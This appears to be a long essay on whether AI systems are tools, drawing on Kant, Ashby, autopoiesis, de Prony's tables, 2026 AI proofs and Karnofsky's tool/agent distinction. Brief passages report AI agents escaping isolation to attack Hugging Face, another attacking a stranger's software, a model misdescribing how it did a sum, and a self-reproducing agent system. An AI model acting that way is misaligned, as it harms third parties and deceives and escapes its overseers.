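A system is self-organising, roughly, if its structure forms through the interaction of its parts, without a plan that specifies that structure. Berrisford's *More on self-organisation varieties* (2017) lists growing crystals, flocks of starlings and cities among the things people have called self-organising. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), a review of the idea's role in research on lifelike machines, accepts that there may be no single agreed definition. Whether AI systems are self-organising therefore depends on the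 account used, and those of Kant, Ashby, and Maturana and Varela give quite different answers.

### Kant's watch and tree

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant compared living things with watches in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Both have parts that make sense only as parts of a whole. In a watch, this is because the watchmaker had an idea of the whole beforehand. One wheel moves another but doesn't make it, and a watch can't make other watches, replace a missing part or repair itself.

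Kant's example of a self-organising being is a tree. It produces other trees of the same species, and it grows by turning what it takes from its surroundings into its own kind of material. Its parts also keep one another alive, since the tree makes the leaves but would die if it repeatedly lost them. Kant concluded that the parts of a self-organising being must produce one another. A machine has only "motive power", the power to move things, while an organism also has a "formative power" that organises matter. He offered this as a principle for how people have to think about organisms when they study them, not as a discovery about how nature really works.

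Kant added that the parts of an "instrument of art", meaning a device that somebody has made, never produce one another. This is close to the claim that a self-organising thing can't be a tool, but it applies only to made things. Kant knew that people also use living things, and a few pages earlier he mentions the reindeer that pulled sleds for the Sámi of northern Europe, whom he calls Laplanders. He thought it would be presumptuous to conclude that nature had put the reindeer there for that purpose. He treated their usefulness to people as separate from their internal organisation.

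### Ashby's argument that no machine organises itself

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life*, he coined the term "self-organizing system" in 1947 to show that a strictly deterministic machine could change its own organisation. But in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), he argued that no machine can do this in the strict sense.

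The statistician Cosma Shalizi restates the argument in a notebook page, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Ashby used "organisation" to mean the rule, *f*, that takes a system from its present state to its next one. To reorganise itself, the system would have to replace *f* with a different rule, *g*.

A counter might go up by one every second until it reaches 10 and then go down by one every second. The display shows 9 both on the way up and on the way down, but a different number follows each time, so the next number must depend on something besides the one displayed. If that is a hidden switch that flips at 10, the counter's full state consists of the number and the switch's position, and a single unchanging rule covers everything it does. Someone who saw only the display might say that the rule had changed from *f*, "add one", to *g*, "subtract one". If a person flips the switch instead, the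 change of rule comes from outside the counter. Counting the person as part of the system gives a larger system with an unchanging rule of its own.

The switch also helps to reconcile Ashby's two papers. Shalizi notes that the 1947 paper showed how a system's organisation can appear to change when some of its variables stay constant for a while and then jump.

Berrisford quotes Ashby's conclusion, "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense." Ashby allowed that a machine *S* could appear to organise itself if it was coupled to another machine *x*, so that *S* changed within the larger whole, *S* + *x*. His example was the homeostat, a model of how an animal adapts, which had to keep a few essential variables within safe limits. If a change in its surroundings pushed them outside those limits, a higher level of the machine reset the connections in the lower level at random. The homeostat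 survived only if the new connections worked. Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a reprint of the 1962 paper, stresses that the new behaviour came from this random resetting and not from an inborn tendency to change.

The argument seems sound, but it doesn't help distinguish AI systems from oaks. Goldstein says that Ashby meant it to apply to living organisms as well as machines, and if an oak doesn't organise itself in this sense, the sense can't be used to tell trees from tools. Shalizi also doubts that most people mean this by self-organisation. Ashby himself accepted a looser use of the word, for parts that start out separate and become joined, and Berrisford quotes him as calling this use "perfectly straightforward".

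### Systems that produce themselves

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela wanted to say what makes something alive. In about 1972, Maturana coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self" and "production". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components. Those components must keep regenerating the network through their interactions, and they must mark the system off from its surroundings. *Towards Autopoietic Computing* (2010) illustrates the idea with a picture of two hands drawing each other, and notes that one hand could not draw itself.

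A cell is the standard example. As Maturana and Varela (1980) explain in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, its DNA helps specify proteins, and the proteins help make more proteins, nucleic acids and fats. Some of these products form the membrane, which keeps the rest close enough together for the reactions to continue.

Maturana and Varela distinguished machines that produce themselves, which they called autopoietic, from machines that produce something else. They counted living systems as autopoietic machines, so they were not contrasting living things with machines. *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* (Whitaker, 2003), a lexicon of their terms, quotes their word for the other kind, "allopoietic". An allopoietic machine produces something different from itself, as a loom produces cloth.

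They applied the definition strictly and did not allow for partly autopoietic systems. A chemical reaction that makes its own catalyst doesn't qualify if it depends on a container, because the container sets the boundary. Reproduction is not part of the definition, since a thing has to exist as a unit before it can reproduce. This seems right, because a mule is almost always sterile but is just as alive as a horse.

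Maturana and Varela's theory addresses a different question from Ashby's, so it does not answer him. Ashby asked whether a system can change its own rule. Maturana and Varela's theory concerns whether a system produces itself, which a cell can do for years under unchanging laws of chemistry. Bich and Arnellos argue in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that reading Ashby's whole framework into Maturana and Varela because of a few shared terms leads to contradictions.

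### Does a model organise itself during training?

Training fits Ashby's picture of two coupled machines almost exactly. The model is *S*, and the training program with its examples is *x*. In the mile converter, the model's rule changed from "multiply by 0" to "multiply by 1.6", but the rule for the whole arrangement, gradient descent, stayed the same. The developers of a large language model may adjust its training settings along the way, but here too something outside the model drives the change.

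Even so, the result can have a structure that nobody planned. Some of the best evidence comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside trained AI models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They built a more readable stand-in for the model and traced which of the stand-in's components affected which others.

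The model added the numbers by two routes. Some components estimated roughly how large the answer was, while others calculated from the 6 and the 9 that it had to end in 5, and together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to at school, though it had not done so. Some of the components for the last digit were also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to a journal, where the model could calculate the year from the volume number.

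No engineer designed these two routes or wrote them into the training program. Researchers had to discover them in the finished model, much as a biologist would in an organism. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but one clear example is enough to show that training can produce organisation that nobody specified.

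It is harder to say whether the model organised *itself*. The weights influence one another, because how training changes each weight depends on the current values of the others. But the score that defines improvement comes from outside the model. For this reason, *Dynamical Equations With Bottom-up Self-Organizing Properties Learn Accurate Dynamical Hierarchies* (2023) contrasts self-organisation with deep learning, the method behind today's language models. According to the paper, self-organisation in machine learning has mostly been limited to variations on a single technique, the self-organising map. It proposes using Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two units when they are active together and does not use an overall score.

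Researchers also speak of "guided self-organisation", which *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* describes as finding or designing a system's dynamics so that it will settle into particular outcomes. That is a fair description of training, because people choose the outcome and the interactions among a great many weights determine how the model reaches it.

Training doesn't come close to meeting Kant's condition or Maturana and Varela's. One weight may affect the value of another, but it doesn't bring the other into existence. The weights don't produce the training program or the chips it runs on.

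### What reorganises when people use a model

After training, a model's weights usually stay fixed, and the model is then much like Kant's watch. If somebody set a block of the weights to zero, the model might still work fairly well, but those weights would stay at zero until somebody restored them.

An AI agent can change more than its model can, because it also includes text and software. One of Shapira and colleagues' office agents could behave differently on Friday because of a note it had written on Monday. In Ashby's terms, the note is like the switch inside the counter. The weights and notes together still follow one rule, but anyone who saw only the agent's behaviour would reasonably say it had reorganised.

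Groups of agents are a better example of self-organisation. The OpenAI agents that got round their isolation and jointly attacked Hugging Face began as separate parts and became joined, a sense of self-organisation that Ashby found unobjectionable. OpenAI supplied the agents and the task but not the connections between them.

None of these agents had to keep itself in existence. Xie (2026), in *Dalek*, points out that people and ordinary software do this for most agents. One program installs the agent, another restarts it after a crash, and a script copies it. If the agent writes useful code, the surrounding software or its operator decides whether that code becomes part of the agent.

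Xie built an experimental system, Dalek, to do these jobs itself. Its design is based on a self-reproducing machine that the mathematician John von Neumann described in 1948. Von Neumann's machine carries a description of itself. A constructor follows the description to build a new machine, and a copier then duplicates the description, without interpreting it, for the new machine. In Dalek, the description is text. A language model writes new components, a separate compiler tests them, and those that pass can be added to the description and included in later copies.

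In one run, three generations of the system carried a new component, and two of them used it to reproduce. The component that controlled reproduction was then retired, and the system could reproduce again after a new version was written from a specification. In a simpler test, with a stand-in for the language model, Xie stopped the machine and deleted the record of one group of components. When the machine restarted, it compared its description with what was there and rebuilt the missing group.

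These are real forms of repair and reproduction, but they depend on a lot of help. The experimenter supplied the specification for the lost component, and people supplied the tasks and the standards of success. A host computer provides processing, storage and a network connection. The machine can't wake itself once it has stopped. A message that crashes the whole system is still there after the restart and crashes it again. Each experiment with a live language model was a single run, so the results show that the process can work but not how often.

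Dalek's offspring inherit the program that calls the language model, but the model runs elsewhere and no generation of Dalek produces it. By Maturana and Varela's standard, the host computer is rather like the container around the chemical reaction. The system doesn't produce the model that writes its new components, even if we treat its "space" as software and accept that it sets its own boundaries there. Xie says explicitly that "self" does not mean the machine has its own intentions or is physically independent of its host.

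The table compares AI systems with a yeast cell, which is clearly alive.

| Sense of self-organisation | Model in training | AI system in use | Yeast cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts form a structure that nobody planned | Yes, towards a goal that people set | Sometimes, in memory and groups of agents | Yes |
| A system changes its own rule (Ashby's strict sense) | No | No | No |
| Parts produce one another (Kant) | No | No | Yes |
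| A network produces its own components and boundary (Maturana and Varela) | No | No | Yes |

### Using things that organise themselves

Even if an AI system did produce and maintain itself, people might still be able to use it as a tool. Bakers mix yeast into dough, where it feeds on sugars and gives off the carbon dioxide that makes the dough rise. The baker is the user, the yeast is the tool and the dough is the target. The yeast is useful to the baker only while it keeps organising itself. With a sourdough starter, for example, the baker takes some for each loaf and feeds the rest with flour and water so that the yeast reproduces and the starter grows back.

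The guide dog grew from a single cell and heals when hurt, and its handler still uses it to cross roads safely. Fagan's farmed honeybee also keeps making and repairing its own body, as a wild one does.

Whitaker explains that a self-producing system can play what Maturana and Varela called an "allopoietic role" in a larger system that somebody observes. Yeast in a brewery, for example, produces more yeast and also helps to produce beer. An observer can describe it either way, depending on what they want to know, and calling it a means of making beer doesn't imply that it has stopped producing itself.

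A good reply to these examples is that people use yeast, dogs and bees *as* tools, but none of them *is* a tool. On this view, "tool" names a kind of thing that gets its organisation from a maker, like Kant's instrument of art. The reply fits the way most people talk, since hardly anybody asked to name three tools would say "yeast". It also fits the definitions of tool use that exclude living things, such as Alcock's and, on Dani and Ramsey's reading, van Lawick-Goodall's.

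The reply does count against inferring that AI systems are tools by kind simply because people use them, since people also use yeast, which is not a tool by kind.

But the reply doesn't support the argument that AI systems can't be tools because they organise themselves. To exclude yeast from the kind "tool", a defender of the argument needs a sense of self-organisation that applies to yeast but not to hammers. Kant's sense and Maturana and Varela's both meet this requirement, but neither applies to current AI systems. AI systems do often have structure that nobody planned, but so do hammers. When steel cools, its atoms interact to form crystals, and the smith controls the heating and cooling but doesn't place the crystals. If unplanned structure stopped something from being a tool by kind, there would be very few tools.

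A language model has far more unplanned structure than a piece of steel, and what it can do depends much more on that structure. This is a good reason to study what is inside a model before relying on it. But anyone who argues that self-organisation keeps a model from being a tool would still have to say at what point a thing stops being a tool, and why.

On Kant's account, a system that produced and maintained itself as a yeast cell does would not be a tool by kind, although people might well go on using it. Xie makes a related point about agents. An agent that does a fixed job under constant human maintenance needs no account of what belongs to it and what doesn't, because "a tool need not define itself". It needs one when it has to modify its own structure with nobody there to maintain it.

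Whatever people call such a system, they would have to plan for it to carry on without them. Unlike a forgotten hammer, a neglected colony of bees may swarm and settle in somebody's chimney. Xie argues that a machine with a definite boundary would be easier to supervise, because it would change through a limited number of channels that people could monitor and block. Dalek records messages and changes to its own make-up, but not yet the files that a component opens directly or the internet connections it makes.

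## Where does automating computation end and automating problem-solving begin?

Many people who call a calculator a tool hesitate to say the same of a system that proves a theorem. The calculator carries out a method that somebody already knew, whereas the theorem-proving system seems to have found the method by itself. This worry is about how much of the work people have done before they hand over the rest, which is a separate issue from how they made the system or whether it organises itself.

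People were dividing up mental work in this way long before they had electronic computers.

### Logarithms made like pins

In the 1790s the French government put the engineer Gaspard de Prony in charge of producing new mathematical tables to go with its decimal measures. De Prony saw that he would not live long enough to finish them by the usual methods. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, a speech from 1824, he recalls opening Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* at the passage on pin-making and deciding "to manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

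De Prony divided his staff into three groups. Four or five mathematicians worked out the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators used the formulas to produce the starting numbers for each sheet, and seventy or eighty others filled in the remaining 99 lines by adding and subtracting. Each person in this last group did 900 to 1,000 sums a day, and hardly any of them knew the theory behind the tables. He noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from those with "the most limited intelligence".

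Charles Babbage thought that a machine could replace the largest group. His difference engine, which he began before the Analytical Engine, made tables by repeated addition. In one trial a small model tabulated x² + x + 41. When x is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the values are 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61. The gaps between them are 2, 4, 6 and 8, which go up by 2 each time. Once someone sets the machine to 41, 2 and 2, it can therefore find the later values by addition alone. It adds 41 + 2 to get 43, then 2 + 2 to get the next gap, 4, and then 43 + 4 to get 47.

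In a letter of 1822, Babbage reported that the model had produced thirty of these numbers in two and a half minutes. He estimated that a full engine would cut the number of calculators needed for de Prony's tables from ninety-six to twelve. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, he predicted that once an engine had replaced the "third section of computers" (a computer was then a person who did calculations), mathematicians would still be needed and would turn to finding better ways of converting formulas into numbers for it.

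In 1950, Turing still used "computer" to mean a person who calculates, and he explained digital machines by comparing them with a human computer. This person follows rules from a book and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". Turing wrote that to make a machine imitate the person in a complex operation, one has to ask how the person does it and translate the answer into instructions. This method works only when someone can explain how to do the job.

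### Who supplies the method, the test and the problem?

The government chose the problem for the French tables, and the mathematicians supplied the method. Somebody also had to decide whether the results were right, so de Prony had every calculation done twice, and the experienced calculators could check the sheets without repeating all the work. When a machine does part of a job, we can likewise ask who chose the problem, who supplied the method and who supplied the test of success.

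A machine automates computation when it carries out a method that a person has supplied. It automates problem-solving when a person supplies only the problem and a test of success, and the machine finds a method or an answer. People may still choose the problems in both cases.

Long multiplication is computation. To multiply 47 by 36, a child learns to multiply 47 by 6 (282), multiply 47 by 30 (1,410) and add the results (1,692). Anyone who follows the steps correctly gets the right answer, so the answer needs no separate test.

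Finding the shortest round trip for a salesperson visiting 10 towns is a less obvious case. The trip can start anywhere, which leaves 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1, or 362,880, orders for the other nine towns. This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are 181,440 different tours. A clerk who took a minute to add up the distances for each one would need more than a year of eight-hour days, but a computer can do it almost at once. Every step is as routine as long multiplication, yet together the steps solve a problem that nobody could solve reliably by looking at the map.

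This is still automated computation, because a person did the problem-solving by thinking of a method that was bound to work: add up the length of every tour and keep the shortest. So a machine can solve a problem for somebody without automating problem-solving in the sense used here.

The same method is impractical for 20 towns, which have about 61 million billion tours. A computer checking a million a second would take about 1,900 years. People therefore use quick rules of thumb, such as always going to the nearest unvisited town, but these can produce a longer tour than necessary. Suppose three towns lie on a straight road, one 2 km west of home and the others 1 km and 5 km east. A traveller who follows the rule goes 1 km east, 3 km back to the western town, 7 km to the far eastern town and 5 km home, a total of 16 km. Going west first takes only 14 km. If a system devised a better rule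 by itself, given only the map and the aim of a short tour, it would be automating problem-solving.

An open conjecture is a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or disproved. If someone writes a proof in a sufficiently formal language, a program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Checking a proof is therefore mechanical, but no known method reliably finds one.

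A computer could search for a proof by writing out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and running the checker on each. If the formal system contains a proof, this method would eventually find it. But an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^1,699 strings of 1,000 characters, so nobody will ever find a serious proof this way. Someone who supplies a method that could never finish in practice has hardly told the computer how to solve the problem.

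| Task | Who supplies the method? | Who supplies the test? | Who chooses the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | A person | Nobody needs to, if the steps are right | A person |
| Shortest tour of 10 towns, by checking them all | A person | A person | A person |
| Proof of an open conjecture by an AI system | The system | People, who can use a proof checker | Usually a person |

### Isn't all of it computation?

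The American researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the classic account of how a machine could solve problems. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they wrote the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon described problem-solving as search. Stating a problem means giving a way to generate possible solutions and a test that recognises a real one. Solving it means generating something that passes the test. There are usually too many possibilities to try them all, so a good problem-solver uses rules of thumb to decide where to look next.

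This account suggests an objection to the distinction between computing and problem-solving. Generating a possible solution, testing it and applying a rule of thumb are all computations. If solving a problem is just searching, then a machine that solves one is only computing. A language model also does only arithmetic, even when it proves a theorem.

The objection is right about the individual steps, but it confuses two levels of description. Most of de Prony's workers only added and subtracted, yet the workshop as a whole made tables of logarithms. Who supplied the method can also depend on the level being described. People supplied the arithmetic that a language model runs on, but if the model proves a conjecture that nobody had been able to prove, no person supplied the method of proof.

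The Logic Theorist is an intermediate case. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote its rules of thumb, so they supplied much of the method of search but not the proofs it found. The British mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests a useful way to think about such cases in his part of Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. He proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it.

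An expert could always guess instead of using hints. If the hints take k bits, or k yes-or-no choices, there are 2^k possible series of hints to try. Gowers therefore suggests a measure like 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof from the right hints. Guessing a single hint, such as whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, involves only two possibilities, while guessing ten involves 1,024. He adds that a surprising hint should count for more, because it changes what the expert was going to try.

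Gowers used hints to measure how hard proofs are, but they also give a rough idea of how much of a method people supply. De Prony's workers needed the whole procedure. A mathematician supplies part of the method by telling an AI system to look for a counterexample in a particular family of number systems, but almost none by only typing out the conjecture.

### Two accounts of what computers could take over

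In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane put the limit of automation close to the boundary between computation and problem-solving. According to Susskind's *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (2017), they assumed that computers replace workers in "routine" tasks, which people can do by following explicit rules, but assist them in problem-solving and complex communication. They relied on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a driver cannot state all the rules for turning across oncoming traffic, so a programmer cannot write them down. In effect, they treated Turing's advice to ask people how they do a job as a limit on what machines could do.

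They gave driving through city traffic as an example of a task that could not "at present" be put into rules, and a type of driverless car appeared two years later. In 2015 Autor used the example of identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse, and an app that does this came out the same year.

By then Autor had revised the explanation, writing in 2014 that machines could infer from human examples the rules that people follow without being able to state them. On this view, tasks that depend on such rules had been more routine than they looked. Levy and Dana Remus made a similar argument in 2016 about predicting judges' decisions.

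Susskind replies that a machine need not follow human rules, whether or not people can state them. One system learned to recognise skin cancer from photographs as accurately as dermatologists by using 129,450 past cases, far more than any doctor could review. He proposes asking whether a task is "routinisable", meaning whether a machine could do it by some routine, possibly one unlike the way people do it.

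He seems to be right, and the point doesn't depend on computers. Grace (2020), in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, points out that making toast over a fire once required somebody to watch the bread and judge when it was done. A toaster replaces this judgement with a steady source of heat at a fixed distance. Carving a rabbit out of chocolate takes knowledge of rabbits and skill with a knife, but using a rabbit-shaped mould takes neither. In both cases a person solved the problem once and built the solution into the device.

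Susskind's proposal predicts very little, because the only known general way to tell whether a task is routinisable is to try to build something that does it.

Open conjectures are a hard case for Autor's revised explanation too, because a system can't infer the rules that people follow in proving a theorem that nobody has proved. But mathematicians have a great deal of unstated knowledge about how to look for proofs, and a model may well pick some of that up from their writing.

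In *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, an essay from about 2022, the software engineer and AI researcher François Chollet divided AI into three kinds. The first, "cognitive automation", put human concepts into software, either as written rules or by fitting a curve to many examples. Chollet placed nearly all the AI of the time in this category. The second, "cognitive assistance", used the same technology to help someone think. The third, "cognitive autonomy", would mean artificial minds that set their own goals and adapted to situations their makers had not planned for. He regarded this as science fiction for the foreseeable future.

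The mathematical results of 2026 have made Chollet's warning that AI was not a magic wand for solving "problems far beyond what you engineered" out of date. But his idea of autonomy combines two abilities that can exist separately. A system may be able to work through a problem that nobody prepared it for without ever choosing a problem for itself.

### What did people contribute to the results of 2026?

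In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with neighbouring points one unit apart has 180 such pairs. If we shrink the grid until points a chess knight's move apart are one unit apart, there are 288. Erdős used much larger grids and chose as his unit a distance that occurred very often. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. More exactly, for any fixed δ above zero, however small, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+δ) once n was large enough.

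In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a series of more complicated number systems, and used known results from algebraic number theory to show that suitable ones exist. For infinitely many values of n, these systems give arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0.

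People both posed the problem and gave it to the model. OpenAI (2026) was testing the model, which it had not built specifically for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős's problems. Alon and colleagues report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to improve the presentation. Gowers says this is the first time AI has solved a famous open problem (famous at least among mathematicians like himself) without human intervention after receiving the question.

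Outside mathematicians then checked the proof, simplified it and improved the result. The original proof gave no value for δ. Alon and colleagues published a short version that gives a value of about 6 × 10^−38, and Will Sawin of Princeton raised it to 0.014.

Opinions differ on how much the model discovered. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website of Erdős's problems, says that to find the same argument, a person would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, think it worth extending the grid to other number systems, and know enough of a specialised theory to complete the argument. Much of the mathematics was already published,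 but nobody had told the model which parts to use or that the conjecture was false.

Outsiders can check the proof more easily than how the model found it. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning and a proof that mathematicians had rewritten, but not the original output.

#### The Jacobian conjecture

In July a counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. These are formulas that turn one list of numbers into another by adding, subtracting and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, the map sends points that are close enough together to different places. According to the conjecture, the map could then be reversed, so even points far apart would never end up in the same place.

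The counterexample takes three numbers x, y and z to these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with school arithmetic. For the first point, x and y are both 0, so every term is 0 except the z in the first line.

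In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls verifying the counterexample extremely quick but thinks anyone searching by brute force was unlikely to find its formula. For the determinant to be constant, more than a thousand terms have to cancel, far more than the number of coefficients a searcher could adjust. Tao then worked through a geometric explanation of why the formula works.

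People had a larger, or at least less clearly defined, part in finding this result. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to work on the conjecture. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) says that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with "work leading to the map". It is unclear from that wording how many hints Alpöge gave. Ramos and colleagues used the proof checker Isabelle to confirm the result in three or more dimensions. The two-dimensional case remains open.

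#### From single problems to long lists

In August, Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved another ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Retraction Watch (2026) counted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

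People contributed very little to each solution here, but they still chose the list, and checking became a much larger share of the work. The Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check, so somebody has to read the arguments in the rest.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a result about the limits of fast calculation, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both had versions for the proof checker Lean. The result concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There is a fast method for working out the determinant of a large table. VP ≠ VNP means that there is none for the permanent, as computer scientists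 had suspected since the late 1970s. The number of additions and multiplications needed must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

This result also bears on whether luck could explain the earlier ones. Gowers at first misheard the news about unit distances and thought the model had proved Erdős right. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer trying lots of things and getting lucky, though he did not claim this had happened. A lucky example can't prove VP ≠ VNP, because the proof has to rule out every fast method, including those no one has thought of.

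| Result | Who chose the problem? | Who found the method? | What checked it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Erdős posed it and OpenAI's staff gave it to the model | The model | Outside mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture | Mathew prompted the question | Claude Fable, with an unclear amount of help from Alpöge | A short calculation, then Isabelle |
| October manuscripts | OpenAI's staff supplied about 4,000 problems | The model, mostly after one prompt | Proof checkers can handle about 45% of the papers |
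| VP ≠ VNP | Computer scientists posed it in the 1970s | AI systems wrote the proofs | Lean |

### Are AI systems choosing the problems too?

People had already posed the unit distance problem, the Jacobian conjecture and the question about permanents. Daniel Litt, another contributor to Alon and colleagues' paper, said that mathematicians pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while the best independent work by AI had come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. OpenAI likewise wrote in May that people "choose the problems that matter".

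AI systems choose smaller problems to work on while solving a large one. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many cooperating agents that ran on the unit distance problem without internet access. It worked in 15 rounds, which the experimenters did not plan. It kept a record of partial results, objections and failed attempts, and used this record to decide what to investigate next. In its 22-page draft, the system independently arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. The experimenters ran it after OpenAI's announcement, so they already knew that the conjecture was false, and telling the system so would have been a valuable hint.

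Deciding what to try next is different from deciding which questions are worth anyone's time. A simple program could produce new questions for ever by asking about unit distances in three dimensions, then four, then five. It is harder to tell which of them are interesting, and no proof checker can test for that. Erdős used money as a rough measure. He offered $300 for an answer to the unit distance problem in 1982 and later raised it to $500, but he had to rely on his own judgement of the problem to set those amounts.

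The models that METR asked to devise new tests of AI had the same difficulty. Gowers nevertheless guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting questions, building theories and formulating definitions. Nothing obvious rules this out, since mathematicians have left a long record of which questions proved fruitful, and a model could learn from that record as it learns from proofs.

People may also give up some of the choosing because they benefit from doing so. Philipp Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in a lecture published by the University of Oxford in 2026 that people often get better results by giving an AI system a high-level goal than by managing each step. He said they become more productive the further up their chain of judgement they bring it in, but he worries that at some point the judgement will no longer be theirs, a condition he calls "autocomplete for life".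 A mathematician who asked a system for a list of promising problems and worked through it from the top would still formally be choosing, but would do little of the thinking.

### Is a problem-solver still a tool?

In the broadest sense of the word, a system can be a tool whether it automates computation or problem-solving. OpenAI used a model to settle a conjecture, much as the salesperson used a computer to find a route. Neither user knew the answer beforehand, but the gorilla that used a stick to test the depth of a pool didn't know the depth either, and the stick was still a tool.

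Tools could be defined more narrowly, as things that only carry out a method their maker or user already has. Dron's demand for determinate results from a file search comes close to this. This definition would include the calculator and exclude the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture, which fits the ordinary feeling that the two are very different.

But the definition gives strange results when applied to people. De Prony's seventy or eighty workers followed a supplied method and his mathematicians did not, yet the workers were no more a kind of tool than the mathematicians were. If following a supplied method doesn't make a person a tool, we need a further reason to think that finding a method stops a machine from being one.

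The boundary matters for how people check the work. If they supply the method, they can check whether it was followed, as de Prony did by having every sum done twice, but if the machine finds its own method, they have to rely on testing the result. Such tests can be unusually reliable in mathematics, because a proof that passes a sound checker is correct however the system found it.

Elsewhere, a test often covers only part of what people want. AISI's agents had a clear test of success, but it didn't restrict their methods, and one agent attacked a stranger's software project.

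## Is an AI system that pursues a goal an agent instead of a tool?

Engineers call an AI system an agent if it chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal, as a coding agent does. Harari holds that AI is an agent and Margaryan that it isn't, but both assume that an agent can't be a tool. Among people who worry about AI safety, the best-known version of this contrast depends on what a program does with an answer after working it out, and has nothing to do with minds.

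### Google Maps and tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute studied the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at nearly all mental work. Its researchers expected an AGI to be an agent and wanted to make sure it had good goals. In a passage that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky complained that they had neglected the difference between agents and tools.

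Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work the same way, and that this should be people's "default picture" of it, because nearly all the software he knew of either worked this way or easily could.

He had already sketched such a program in an email to Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. In the exchange, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited for publication, the program goes roughly as follows:

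1. Work out from the user's request what would count as a good outcome.
2. Take each possible action in turn, predict its outcome from a fixed set of data, and score that outcome.
3. Keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action to the user, with its likely consequences.

An agent would make the same calculation but carry out the action at step 4 instead of reporting it. Suppose a company wants to cut its heating bill. A tool might report that turning the heating off at weekends would save the most money but that the pipes could freeze in January, whereas an agent would turn the heating off. *Tools versus agents*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of a system that has to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure every disease. Anybody who read the plans before they were carried out would know to reject the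 first.

Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a tool to deceive anyone. Neither the calculation nor the report is an instruction to make anything happen, so he thought it a mistake to describe the program as wanting something. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting some, and people could decide whether to.

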